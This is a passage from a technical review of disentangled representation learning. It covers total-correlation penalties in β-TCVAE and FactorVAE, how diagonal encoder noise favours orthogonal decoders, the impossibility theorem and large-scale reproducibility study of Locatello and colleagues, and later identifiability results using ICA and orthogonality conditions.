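Their own method scored 0.34. It gives the network several linked codes, some under light pressure and some under heavy, and each link can only stretch or shrink individual coordinates. When they allowed any linear map between the codes, including rotations, the MIG of the main code fell from 0.35 to 0.24. Heavy pressure on one code therefore helped the main code much more when the two had to share the same axes.

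### Statistical independence

The second explanation comes from splitting the KL term further. An earlier section showed that its average equals I(X;Z) plus the mismatch between the overall distribution of codes, q(z), and the prior. If the prior treats its coordinates as independent, the mismatch has two parts of its own:

log [q(z)/p(z)] = log [q(z)/∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)] + Σⱼ log [q(zⱼ)/p(zⱼ)].

Here q(zⱼ) is the overall distribution of coordinate j alone. Averaging over codes gives

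average KL = I(X;Z) + total correlation + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ)‖p(zⱼ)).

The total correlation is zero only when the coordinates are independent. The last sum measures how far each coordinate's marginal distribution is from its prior.

For example, suppose the codes follow a two-dimensional Gaussian in which each coordinate has variance 1 and the correlation is 0.8. Each coordinate matches its prior, so the sum of the per-coordinate KL terms is zero, and the total correlation is −½ ln(1 − 0.8²), or 0.51 nats. Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes the coordinates independent, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. The total correlation falls to zero, and the per-coordinate sum rises to 0.51 nats. The ordinary KL term is the same for both codes, but a loss that puts extra weight on total correlation favours the rotated code.

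Chen and colleagues argue that β-VAE succeeds because of the total correlation term. Raising β also penalizes I(X;Z) more heavily, which removes detail that the decoder needs. Their β-TCVAE therefore multiplies only the total correlation by β and leaves the other two terms at their usual weight. Kim and Mnih independently reached an equivalent objective with FactorVAE, which adds γ times the total correlation to the ordinary VAE loss. In theory, a γ of 5 corresponds to a β of 6.

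The difficulty is that q(z) depends on every image in the dataset. For a batch of M images out of N, Chen and colleagues approximate it at a code z by

q(z) ≈ (1/NM) Σⱼ q(z|xⱼ),

where the sum runs over the batch. This estimate is biased but needs no extra network.

Kim and Mnih instead train a discriminator to tell a batch of codes from a second batch, made by shuffling each coordinate separately among the images. Shuffling removes any dependence between coordinates. If D is the probability the discriminator gives that a code is unshuffled, the average of log[D/(1 − D)] over real codes estimates the total correlation. A code with D = 0.8 contributes 1.39 nats, and one with D = 0.5 contributes nothing. The discriminator consistently underestimated the true total correlation, but a larger γ still lowered the true value. The underestimate is probably one reason FactorVAE's best γ on dSprites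 was about 40, while Chen and colleagues used β = 6.

DIP-VAE, from Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, avoids estimating q(z) by matching only its covariance to that of the prior. As Locatello and colleagues (2020) write it out in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the first version adds

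λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ² + λ₂ Σᵢ (Cᵢᵢ − 1)²

to the loss, where C is the covariance matrix of the encoder's means. The first sum penalises correlation between coordinates. The second keeps every coordinate in use, which can split one factor over several coordinates if the code has more of them than it needs. The second version uses the covariance of the noisy codes and suits that case better, since an unused coordinate can reach a variance of 1 through noise alone.

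Matching covariances is a weaker requirement than independence. If z₁ is a standard Gaussian and z₂ is (z₁² − 1)/√2, both have variance 1 and they are uncorrelated, even though z₁ completely determines z₂.

### How much does penalising dependence help?

In Kim and Mnih's test on dSprites, FactorVAE scored higher than β-VAE although both models had a reconstruction error of about 45, so its lead did not come from keeping more detail. On 3D Shapes, a set of 480,000 colour images of an object in a room, the two models' best average scores were similar, and FactorVAE's reconstruction error was only about 1.5% lower.

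Chen and colleagues found that β-TCVAE had the highest median MIG of the methods they compared, although about half of its runs could still score poorly. When they built FactorVAE from fully connected layers, it did worse than β-VAE on dSprites.

Later comparisons give mixed results. The table adds figures from *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) and *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026). Each entry is the average MIG over ten seeds.

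| Study | Dataset | β-VAE | FactorVAE | β-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zietlow and colleagues | dSprites | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Zietlow and colleagues | 3D Shapes | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Wu, Mo and colleagues | dSprites | 0.17 | – | 0.29 |
| Wu, Mo and colleagues | 3D Shapes | 0.42 | – | 0.49 |
| Simon and colleagues | dSprites | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Simon and colleagues | 3D Shapes | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

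On dSprites, the penalty on total correlation raises scores by 0.02 to 0.12 in all three studies. On 3D Shapes, the gains are smaller than the variation between seeds, and in one study FactorVAE did much worse than β-VAE. β-VAE's scores on that dataset range from 0.23 to 0.60, so the choice of settings matters more than the choice between β-VAE and β-TCVAE.

Chen and colleagues found more direct evidence about the cause by removing the penalty on I(X;Z) from β-TCVAE while keeping the other two terms. They saw no significant difference in performance. Kim and Mnih had also doubted that this penalty was necessary, noting that InfoGAN separates factors while *rewarding* information between the image and part of its code.

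Independence cannot be the full explanation either. A code that carries no information about the input has a total correlation of zero, as Kim and Mnih point out, so penalising total correlation is useful only if something else keeps information in the code. The penalty also removes only some of the codes that mix factors. When the overall distribution of codes is a standard Gaussian, every rotation of it has independent coordinates, so the penalty cannot distinguish between them. Locatello and colleagues generalised this problem into an impossibility result.

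Dependent factors raise a further problem. Chen and colleagues trained β-TCVAE on faces that varied only in two pose angles, with some combinations of angles up to four times as common as others. The model could still separate the two angles, though less often than with evenly sampled data. If independence were the only pressure, training should favor some mixture of the angles that removes the dependence.

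### The shape of the noise

An ordinary VAE draws the noise in each coordinate independently, so the noise's covariance matrix is diagonal. Developers chose this form mainly because it is simple to compute. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, show that it also makes some rotations of the latent coordinates score better than others.

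1. A coordinate in use has σ well below 1, so its KL term is roughly ½(μ² − 1) − ln σ. Rotating the means does not change the sum of μ² over coordinates. If the total KL is fixed, the product of the σs is therefore fixed too, and less noise in one coordinate means more in another.
2. Let cⱼ be the change in the decoded image per unit of coordinate j. When the noise is small, it adds a squared error of about Σⱼ σⱼ²‖cⱼ‖².
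3. For a fixed product of σs, this error is lowest when every coordinate contributes equally. A coordinate with a large effect on the image gets little noise, and one with a small effect gets more.
4. The lowest possible error then depends on the product of the lengths ‖cⱼ‖.
5. Rotating the code changes the lengths and angles of the cⱼ but not the volume of the box that they span. For a given volume, the product of the lengths is smallest when the cⱼ are at right angles.

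In the best code, therefore, changes to different coordinates move the image in perpendicular directions, meaning that the dot product of the pixel changes is zero. In the linear case, PCA finds these directions.

In one example, two coordinates have squared lengths of 50 and 3. Their product is 150, and the lowest error is 24.5 in suitable units. A 45-degree rotation changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5. The sum is still 53, but the product rises to 686 and the lowest error to 52.4. The original coordinates give a lower error because the encoder can use less precision for the one that hardly affects the image.

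If the encoder could correlate its noise across coordinates, it could adapt the noise to any rotation, and this advantage would disappear. Rolínek and colleagues tested that prediction by training a β-VAE with a full covariance matrix. The disentanglement score below is a variant of the MIG. The last column shows how far the decoder's directions are from perpendicular, so lower is better.

| Model on dSprites | Disentanglement | Distance from orthogonality |
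|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, diagonal noise | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| VAE, diagonal noise | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| β-VAE, full covariance | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.09 | 1.62 |
| Untrained decoder | – | 1.86 |

With full covariance, β-VAE does little better than an autoencoder with no noise or KL term. The full-covariance model still has the KL penalty, so the penalty alone can't be enough to give each factor its own coordinate. Among β-VAEs that differed only in seed and training length, those with more orthogonal decoders tended to score higher.

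The proof simplifies the problem by treating the decoder as linear around each code and assuming that each coordinate is either clearly in use or close to the prior. The second assumption held well in practice. On dSprites with ten coordinates, the simplified KL term stayed within 3% of the true one for the last 90.6% of training.

Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, give a formula for the connection. With Gaussian pixel noise of variance 1, the best covariance Σ for the encoder's noise approximately satisfies

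Σ⁻¹ = I + JᵀJ/β,

where J is the matrix whose columns are the cⱼ. The off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ are the dot products between columns. If the encoder can produce only a diagonal Σ, training pushes those dot products towards zero. The formula also shows how β enters: a single coordinate with ‖c‖² = 9 has a noise variance of 0.10 at β = 1 and 0.31 at β = 4. A larger β means more noise, so its placement matters more.

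They checked the formula by allowing noise to be correlated within blocks of two or three coordinates but not between blocks. In many of the MNIST examples they examined, JᵀJ took on a similar block pattern. The form of the noise therefore shapes the decoder even when it is not diagonal.

In their analysis, rotating two coordinates that have equal noise does not change the loss. Horizontal and vertical position in dSprites are close to this case, since moving a shape one pixel sideways changes the image about as much as moving it one pixel up, and the two received equal shares of the capacity in the capacity experiment. β-VAE still tends to separate them, which the local argument alone does not explain.

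### Small changes to the images

If β-VAE follows the directions in which images vary most, its success depends on those directions matching the factors people care about. Zietlow and colleagues tested this by altering the images slightly without changing the factors.

They first trained several β-VAEs and chose the one that separated the factors best and the one that mixed them most. They then trained a network to add to each image a small pattern that depended only on that image's factors. The pattern had to make the images easier to rebuild from the mixed code and harder from the separated one. No pixel changed by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on 3D Shapes. As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum size. They trained new models on the original, patterned and noisy images and measured the MIG.

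| Method | dSprites: original | Altered | Random noise | 3D Shapes: original | Altered | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On 3D Shapes, random noise does not harm any of the three VAEs, while the designed pattern removes most of their disentanglement. The results on dSprites are less clear, because random noise also lowers the scores and hurts FactorVAE more than the designed pattern does. Zietlow and colleagues think the noise hides the weaker factors, such as rotation, which change few pixels.

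The results on the altered images are also evidence against independence as the main cause. The factors were exactly as independent as before, but the methods that penalise total correlation failed too, though β-TCVAE kept more of its score than β-VAE on both datasets. Retuning the penalty's strength restored the scores only when the penalty was so strong that the code had too few active coordinates to hold every factor.

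Permutation contrastive learning (PCL), a non-VAE method that learns from the order of images in a sequence, was unaffected. Its result confirms that the factors were still recoverable. It isn't evidence that PCL would be a better choice for the same task, because PCL used ordering information that the unordered images do not contain.

### Orthogonality without a VAE

Simon and colleagues include functional orthogonality in their definition of a factor, meaning that at every point, changing one factor alters the image in a direction perpendicular to the effects of all the others. This condition concerns how factors act on the image, not how often their values occur together. For instance, hair length and gender are statistically dependent, but they could still affect an image in different ways.

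This local condition isn't enough. A ball's position on a rectangular field can be described by x and y or by its distance and angle from the centre, and both pairs of coordinates are perpendicular. Simon and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that every combination of factor values must be possible. Here x and y satisfy it, but distance and angle don't, because the greatest possible distance depends on the angle.

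Under both conditions and some technical assumptions, the factors can provably be recovered from the data alone, up to their order and a stretching of each one's scale, even if they are not independent.

The second condition may also explain how β-VAE separates horizontal from vertical position. Positions in dSprites fill a square, but the prior favours a Gaussian code, so an encoder that keeps the axes separate must stretch each axis more near its ends. For a shape near the left edge but halfway up, the horizontal stretch is then larger than the vertical, and the lengths ‖cⱼ‖ differ. This breaks the tie with a rotated code, whose directions would not be perpendicular there.

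Simon and colleagues used normalising flows for their main experiments. A flow is an invertible network that turns data into codes with a simple distribution, and training maximises the exact probability of the data. They show that a flow's loss contains the same total correlation term as a VAE's, but no penalty on I(X;Z). Ordinary flows generally do not separate factors, which is further evidence that pressure towards independence isn't enough to separate them.

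In one experiment, 720 flows were trained on artificial data with three, six or nine factors, half of them with an added penalty on non-perpendicular directions. All the flows fitted the data well, but those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors. Those with it often recovered them almost perfectly, and dependent factors were about as easy to recover as independent ones.

This shows that neither a VAE nor an information penalty is necessary for the effect, at least when the data satisfy the conditions. The researchers generated the data with perpendicular effects, so they did not test whether photographs have them. A flow also has as many code coordinates as input values, so there was no bottleneck to discard information. The researchers acknowledge that enforcing orthogonality efficiently on large images remains an open problem.

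In their image experiment, they did the opposite and removed the source of orthogonality from a β-VAE. They replaced the encoder's diagonal Gaussian with a flexible distribution produced by a flow and kept the rest of the architecture and the training procedure the same.

| Dataset | Measure | Diagonal noise | Flexible noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | MIG | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| dSprites | DCI disentanglement | 0.19 | 0.10 |
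| 3D Shapes | MIG | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 3D Shapes | DCI disentanglement | 0.53 | 0.18 |

Three other scores also fell on both datasets. A more flexible encoder should fit the prior better and so make the coordinates more independent, which would raise the scores if independence were the cause. The change could have made training harder in some unrelated way, but Rolínek and colleagues saw a similar drop with a much simpler change to the noise.

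### Is it the information bottleneck?

The evidence favours the geometric account of why factors get separate coordinates. Two groups removed the diagonal restriction in different ways while keeping the KL penalty, and disentanglement fell sharply in both cases. The capacity account is compatible with this result because it explains which factors are encoded and why some need more precision than others. Penalising total correlation can improve disentanglement, but the altered images show that it depends on much the same features of the data.

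When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty on I(X;Z), they also removed much of the encoder's reason to keep its noise, because the other two terms discourage very small σ only once the codes barely overlap. If noise is what aligns factors with coordinates, one might expect the scores to have fallen, but they did not. Perhaps enough noise remained, or perhaps the heavier penalty on total correlation compensated for the lost noise. Measuring σ in such models would help to decide between these explanations.

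The information bottleneck therefore only partly explains why the factors separate. Mutual information is the same for a code and any rotation of it, so limiting information cannot favour one over the other. Rotation matters in a VAE because the rotated code must also have diagonal noise. In Rolínek and colleagues' example, the rotated code needs less noise to match the original's reconstruction error, which adds ln(52.4/24.5), or 0.76 nats, to its KL term. At β = 4, that raises the loss by 3.0. With unrestricted noise, the two codes would have the same KL term at the same error, so no value of β would favour either.

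## Do the disentanglement results hold up under independent testing?

Most of the high disentanglement scores came from the groups that proposed the methods, and each group used its own architecture, random seeds and metric. Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can separate the factors of an arbitrary dataset using only its images. They then trained more than 12,000 models to compare the main existing methods under the same conditions.

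### The impossibility theorem

Suppose two factors, z₁ and z₂, are independent standard Gaussians. They could be an object's size and brightness. A decoder g turns each pair of values into an image. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,

b = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

The new coordinates a and b each have variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Uncorrelated coordinates of a joint Gaussian are independent, so a and b are also independent standard Gaussians. A second decoder that undoes the rotation and then applies g produces the same images with the same probabilities, so even an unlimited supply of images would not be enough to tell which pair of factors generated them.

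A code with one coordinate for size (z₁) and one for brightness (z₂) is perfectly disentangled if size and brightness are the true factors. If the true factors are instead a and b, the same code is completely entangled, because raising z₁ by 1 raises a by 0.71 and lowers b by 0.71.

The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors that have a probability density. Infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave their joint distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. For example, if two factors are uniform between 0 and 1, one can replace each value with the Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotate the pair, and convert back. One such rotation turns (0.84, 0.5) into (0.76, 0.24), and the transformed pairs still fill the unit square evenly.

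Hyvärinen and Pajunen had proved a similar result in 1999 for nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent sources from a nonlinear mixture. Locatello and colleagues say their main novelty was explicitly constructing two sets of factors that are completely entangled with each other.

### What can break the tie

The theorem assumes that the factors are independent and have a density, that the method is trained only on separate images, and that any decoder is allowed. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors. The assumption about decoders is the furthest from practice. Under the theorem, g and "undo a rotation, then apply g" are equally plausible decoders, but a VAE with diagonal noise favours decoders whose coordinates change the image in perpendicular directions.

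Locatello and colleagues accept that such preferences, which they call inductive biases, can make disentanglement possible, but they stress that both the method and the data need them. The method has to favour some codes over others, and those codes have to match the factors people care about. When Zietlow and colleagues altered the images, the method's bias stayed the same but no longer matched the factors, and the scores fell sharply.

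Extra information can also distinguish the disentangled code from the rotated one. Suppose the training images come in pairs that differ only in size. Within each pair, only one coordinate changes in the disentangled code, whereas both change in the rotated code. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) uses paired images in this way. According to the survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022), the method does not require labels showing which factors the two images share.

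A related approach uses an observed variable, such as the time or place of a recording, that shifts the distribution of the factors. According to the summary of earlier work in *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), this variable can make the factors identifiable if they are independent given its value and it affects them strongly enough. For example, suppose that in one group of images size has a variance of 4 and brightness still has a variance of 1. Size and brightness remain independent in that group, but a and b now have a correlation of −0.6, so only the original pair is independent in every group.

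### More than 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues tested six methods: β-VAE, Burgess and colleagues' version with a growing budget, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and the two versions of DIP-VAE. They trained each method with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on seven datasets, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models used the same convolutional architecture and a ten-coordinate code.

Four of the datasets were existing collections, including dSprites and 3D Shapes. The other three were harder versions of dSprites, with randomly coloured shapes, noisy backgrounds, or backgrounds cut from Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, added a dataset of robot arm photographs, and training on it brought the total to over 14,000 models.

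Locatello and colleagues measured how much of the variation in disentanglement scores they could predict from the training settings. The objective alone explained 37% on average, and the objective and penalty strength together explained 59%. Including penalty strength therefore added 22 percentage points, and 41% of the variation remained unexplained.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
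| Objective | 37% |
| Penalty strength, for a given objective | 22% |
| Random seed | 41% |

They conclude that the seed and the penalty strength matter more than the objective. This is true of the two combined, but the objective matters more than the strength alone. The objective's measured effect may also be too large, because they fixed six strengths for each method in advance, and a method whose range suited a dataset badly would look like a bad objective.

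No method was consistently best. A run with a lucky random seed and a poorly chosen penalty strength often beat a run with an unlucky seed and a well-chosen one. This casts doubt on comparisons that use only a few seeds, and on the original β-VAE score of 99.23%, which excluded the lower half of the results. Simon and colleagues followed Locatello and colleagues' setup and trained β-VAE on dSprites with ten seeds. It averaged 82% on a version of the same score, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The tests differ in detail, so the discarded runs may not explain the whole gap.

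The experiment also exposed a problem with penalising dependence between coordinates. These penalties mostly act on noisy samples of the code, but people normally use the code's mean. As Locatello and colleagues raised the penalty, the total correlation of the samples generally fell, but the total correlation of the means generally rose. DIP-VAE's first version was the exception, because it penalises correlation between the means directly.

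The encoder's noise can hide dependence between latent coordinates. Suppose the means of two coordinates have a correlation of 0.9 and a variance of 0.1 each, and the encoder adds independent noise of variance 0.9 to each coordinate. The samples then have a correlation of only 0.09, and their total correlation is 0.004 nats, compared with 0.83 nats for the means.

### Choosing a good model without labels

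If seeds matter this much, a user needs a way to recognise a good run without labels. Locatello and colleagues checked whether the reconstruction error, the KL term, the ELBO or the estimated total correlation could identify the better models. They found some correlations with disentanglement, but no pattern that held across datasets and disentanglement scores.

They also tested whether settings transfer by taking the method and penalty strength that scored best on a labelled dataset, training a model with a different seed, and comparing it with a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the transferred settings did at least as well in the larger version of the study.

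| | Different dataset | Same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Different score | 52.7% | 62.1% |
| Same score | 59.6% | 81.9% |

Guessing would achieve about 50%. Good settings therefore carry over well to a new seed on the same dataset, but do only slightly better than chance on a new dataset. Transfer to a new dataset is the case that matters in practice, because the new dataset is the one without labels.

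*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) points to two possible ways around the problem. One is a heuristic by Duan and colleagues that selects models by their stability, without labels. The other is to accept a small amount of supervision. Related work by the same group suggests that about 100 labelled images may be enough to compare models, although *A Sober Look* found that scores computed from 100 images were much less stable than those from 10,000.

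### The scores measure different things

Even with plenty of labels, the choice of score can determine which model ranks higher. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* compares a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE trained on 3D Shapes whose latent traversals look about equally good. The FactorVAE had the higher mutual information gap, 0.66 to 0.33, but the DIP-VAE had the higher DCI disentanglement score, 0.94 to 0.77.

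The mutual information gap falls when several coordinates share one factor, but it can stay high when one coordinate mixes several factors. DCI disentanglement falls in that second case. The two scores correlated well across all the models, so they usually rank the same runs highly, but a small lead on one is weak evidence of a lead on the other.

The ranking also depends on how one measures the link between factors and coordinates. Locatello and colleagues applied the same scoring formula to mutual information, the feature importances of a tree-based classifier and the accuracy of a linear classifier, and got different rankings of the models. They recommend the DCI formula, ideally with both mutual information and feature importances.

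### Do later tasks need fewer examples?

A common argument for disentanglement is that later tasks should be easier to learn if each factor has its own coordinate. Locatello and colleagues tested this on the simplest such task, predicting the factors themselves from the code. They trained logistic regression and boosted decision trees on between 10 and 10,000 labelled images.

Models with higher disentanglement scores tended to give more accurate predictions on the dSprites datasets and to some extent on 3D Shapes, but the link was weak or absent on the other datasets. Part of the link may be an artefact, since some disentanglement scores also rise when the code contains more information about the factors.

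To measure how quickly the classifiers learned, they divided the accuracy with 100 examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Higher disentanglement did not reliably raise this ratio. The main exception was 3D Shapes with decision trees, where the more disentangled models also did better with 100 examples. However, the ratio can rank a useless code above a good one. A code that gives 20% accuracy at both sizes scores 1, while a code that gives 60% and then 90% scores 0.67. Some of the models that lost the shapes on the *Scream* backgrounds scored well for this reason.

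Separate coordinates also help relatively little in predicting one factor, because a classifier can easily undo a rotation. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Locatello, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) used a harder task, solving puzzles like those in Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the network has to choose it from six candidates. In every row, between one and three factors stay constant while the others vary.

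When a factor stays constant along a row, its coordinate in a disentangled code stays constant too. If the code is rotated, each coordinate may change because it also depends on a factor that varies. The code still contains the relation, but the network has to learn how to extract it.

The team trained 360 encoders on versions of dSprites and 3D Shapes, using β-VAE and its relatives, and then trained 3,600 reasoning networks on the encoders' codes. Most encoders reconstructed the images well, so the networks had similar information to work with. Networks that used more disentangled codes learned faster and from fewer puzzles. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* repeated the 3D Shapes experiment with encoders trained on pairs of images and also found a benefit, but only when the reasoning network had seen few puzzles. With few puzzles, encoders with a lower loss on the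 paired images led to better reasoning, so the training loss could help choose a model.

The two sets of results are compatible. Disentanglement seems to speed up learning when a task depends on comparing individual factors, and the benefit fades as the training data grow. Neither set supports a general claim that disentangled codes need fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues also doubt that disentanglement caused the gains in earlier applications such as DARLA.

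### New combinations of familiar factors

Someone who has seen red squares and blue circles can imagine a blue square. We might expect a network with separate coordinates for colour and shape to do the same. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero and colleagues (2021) tested this by removing combinations of factors from the training images.

According to *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), the result depended on how many combinations of factors were missing from the training data. Highly disentangled VAEs coped when a single combination of all the factors was missing, such as one shape at one size, rotation and position. They failed when all combinations that shared certain factor values were missing, such as all hearts on the right-hand side of the image.

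Montero and colleagues got the same outcome when they gave the model the true factor values as its code, so poorly disentangled codes cannot be the only cause. The failure must lie partly in the decoder, which has never learned to draw a heart on the right. Even with separate inputs for shape and position, a network may not learn to treat their effects separately.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Lost in Latent Space* cites a study by Schott and colleagues of 17 learning approaches, in which generalisation dropped significantly on more realistic data and in harder conditions. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) identifies the hard case as factors that interact, such as shape and rotation, since turning a heart changes different pixels from turning a square. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) still calls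 the relationship between disentanglement and generalisation to new combinations an open debate, and notes that Montero and colleagues covered only some kinds of architecture.

### A comparison with neurons

Some evidence for β-VAE's coordinates comes from neuroscience. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, compared a β-VAE trained on faces with recordings from a face-processing area of the macaque brain. They found that single coordinates, for properties such as age or gender, corresponded closely to the responses of single neurons. They could also reconstruct recognisable faces from the signals of a handful of neurons.

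By the impossibility theorem, images alone do not determine the axes, so if a brain and a β-VAE end up with similar ones, they may share a bias. The researchers suggest that the visual system may be optimising a disentangling objective, but this claim is much stronger than the match supports. Different learning processes could find the same axes if those axes account for the most visible differences between faces. The match also does not make β-VAE training more reliable from one seed to the next.

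### A plain autoencoder can do as well

Nelson, Fumero, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, matched β-VAE on standard benchmarks with a much simpler method. They trained an ordinary autoencoder, without noise or a KL term, and then applied linear independent component analysis (ICA) to its codes.

ICA first rescales the codes so that they are uncorrelated with equal variance. It then searches for the rotation that makes the coordinates as independent as possible, usually by making their distributions as non-Gaussian as possible. If two factors are uniform, each has a flat distribution, but after a 45-degree rotation each coordinate has a triangular one, so ICA can detect the rotation and undo it. If both factors are Gaussian, ICA fails because rotation leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

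The comparison used four datasets: 3D Shapes, photographs of a robot arm, and computer-generated images of a living room and of a kitchen. Modularity, explicitness and compactness correspond to Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement, informativeness and completeness, but here a higher score is better for all three. The table gives averages over the datasets.

| Method | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
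|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Plain autoencoder with ICA | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

The autoencoder with ICA had the highest modularity and explicitness, which Nelson and colleagues consider the most important of the three measures. Its lead in modularity comes almost entirely from 3D Shapes, where it scored 0.79 against β-VAE's 0.59. On the other three datasets, the two methods were within 0.04 of each other. β-VAE was clearly more compact on average, so it is fairer to say the simple method rivals it than beats it.

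Nelson and colleagues took the β-VAE and β-TCVAE figures from a 2023 study by Hsu and colleagues and followed its protocol, which uses labels to select the best model. The comparison therefore shows the best result each method can achieve and doesn't solve the problem of choosing a model without labels. The autoencoder does have a practical advantage, since Nelson and colleagues varied only its weight decay.

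The result makes it harder to credit the information penalty with disentanglement on these datasets. ICA applied directly to pixels scored only 42% in Higgins and colleagues' original test, so the autoencoder's step of turning images into a compact code is essential. But neither the autoencoder nor ICA penalizes mutual information. β-VAE's penalty may even remove some of the non-Gaussian structure that ICA relies on, because it pulls the overall distribution of codes towards a Gaussian.

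Nelson and colleagues prove that the combination works if the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, the autoencoder reconstructs perfectly, and both the true image-generating process and the learned decoder nearly preserve distances. The last condition means that equal steps in a factor produce roughly equal changes in the image. This rules out the transformation of uniform factors described earlier, because that transformation stretches some regions and squeezes others. The only remaining ambiguity is a rotation, which ICA can find.

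They also applied ICA to a large pretrained model of cell images to detect the effects of altering a gene. Differences between batches of experiments can hide those effects, so they tested a classifier on plates of cells it had not seen. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random altered sample above a random unaltered one.

| Gene | Original code | Rescaled | Rescaled, random rotation | Rescaled, ICA rotation |
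|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYP11B1 | 66.3% | 69.2% | 67.8% | 70.9% |
| EIF3H | 68.2% | 72.4% | 72.5% | 74.9% |
| HCK | 67.0% | 69.3% | 66.8% | 71.1% |
| MTOR | 66.3% | 69.0% | 67.9% | 70.5% |
| PLK1 | 80.3% | 81.1% | 79.2% | 81.5% |
| SRC | 66.0% | 69.4% | 67.6% | 70.6% |

The last two columns contain the same information on different axes, and ICA's axes score two to four points higher for every gene. This is unusually clear evidence that the choice of axes can help a later task. The classifier used decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time, so a classifier that can combine coordinates freely might gain less.

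### When can factors be recovered at all?

Recent theory specifies which restrictions on the data are enough to avoid the impossibility theorem. For dependent factors, Simon and colleagues' theorem requires that the factors have perpendicular effects on the image and that every combination of their values can occur. For independent factors, the second condition is unnecessary if at most one factor is Gaussian, as in ICA. Both proofs also assume that varying several factors together never reveals structure that was invisible when each varied alone.

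Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, avoid assumptions about how the factors are distributed and look only at how they act on the image. In their strictest version, no pixel depends on more than one factor. Any learned decoder with the same property must then recover the true factors, provided that none of them can be split into smaller independent parts. This condition fits two objects in separate regions of an image, but not the size and position of a single object. A looser version lets two factors affect some of the same pixels, as long as each also affects pixels that the other does not.

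A white square on a black background shows how much the choice of condition matters. Moving the square sideways changes pixels along its left and right edges, and enlarging it changes pixels along all four. The first set of pixels lies inside the second, so size and horizontal position fail even Matthes and colleagues' looser condition. But they satisfy Simon and colleagues' condition. Moving the square right brightens its right edge and darkens its left, while enlarging it brightens both, so the two edges' contributions to the dot product cancel.

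Each theorem therefore covers different data, and its conditions concern the true generating process, which nobody can inspect for ordinary photographs. Cunningham (2026), in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*, considers this a reason to stop looking for one set of factors that generated the whole dataset. Pretrained encoders often have features with disentangled properties without being designed for it. Cunningham thinks generative methods, by contrast, have not consistently produced codes that help with later tasks.

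Cunningham's alternative defines factors separately around each data point. It uses the encoder to measure distances between nearby images and looks for directions along which the probability of the data varies independently, to second order. Because the definition is local, the encoder does not have to be invertible, and the factors can differ from one image to another. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered the known sources on several curved surfaces, while whether ordinary independent component analysis succeeded depended on the coordinates used to describe the data.
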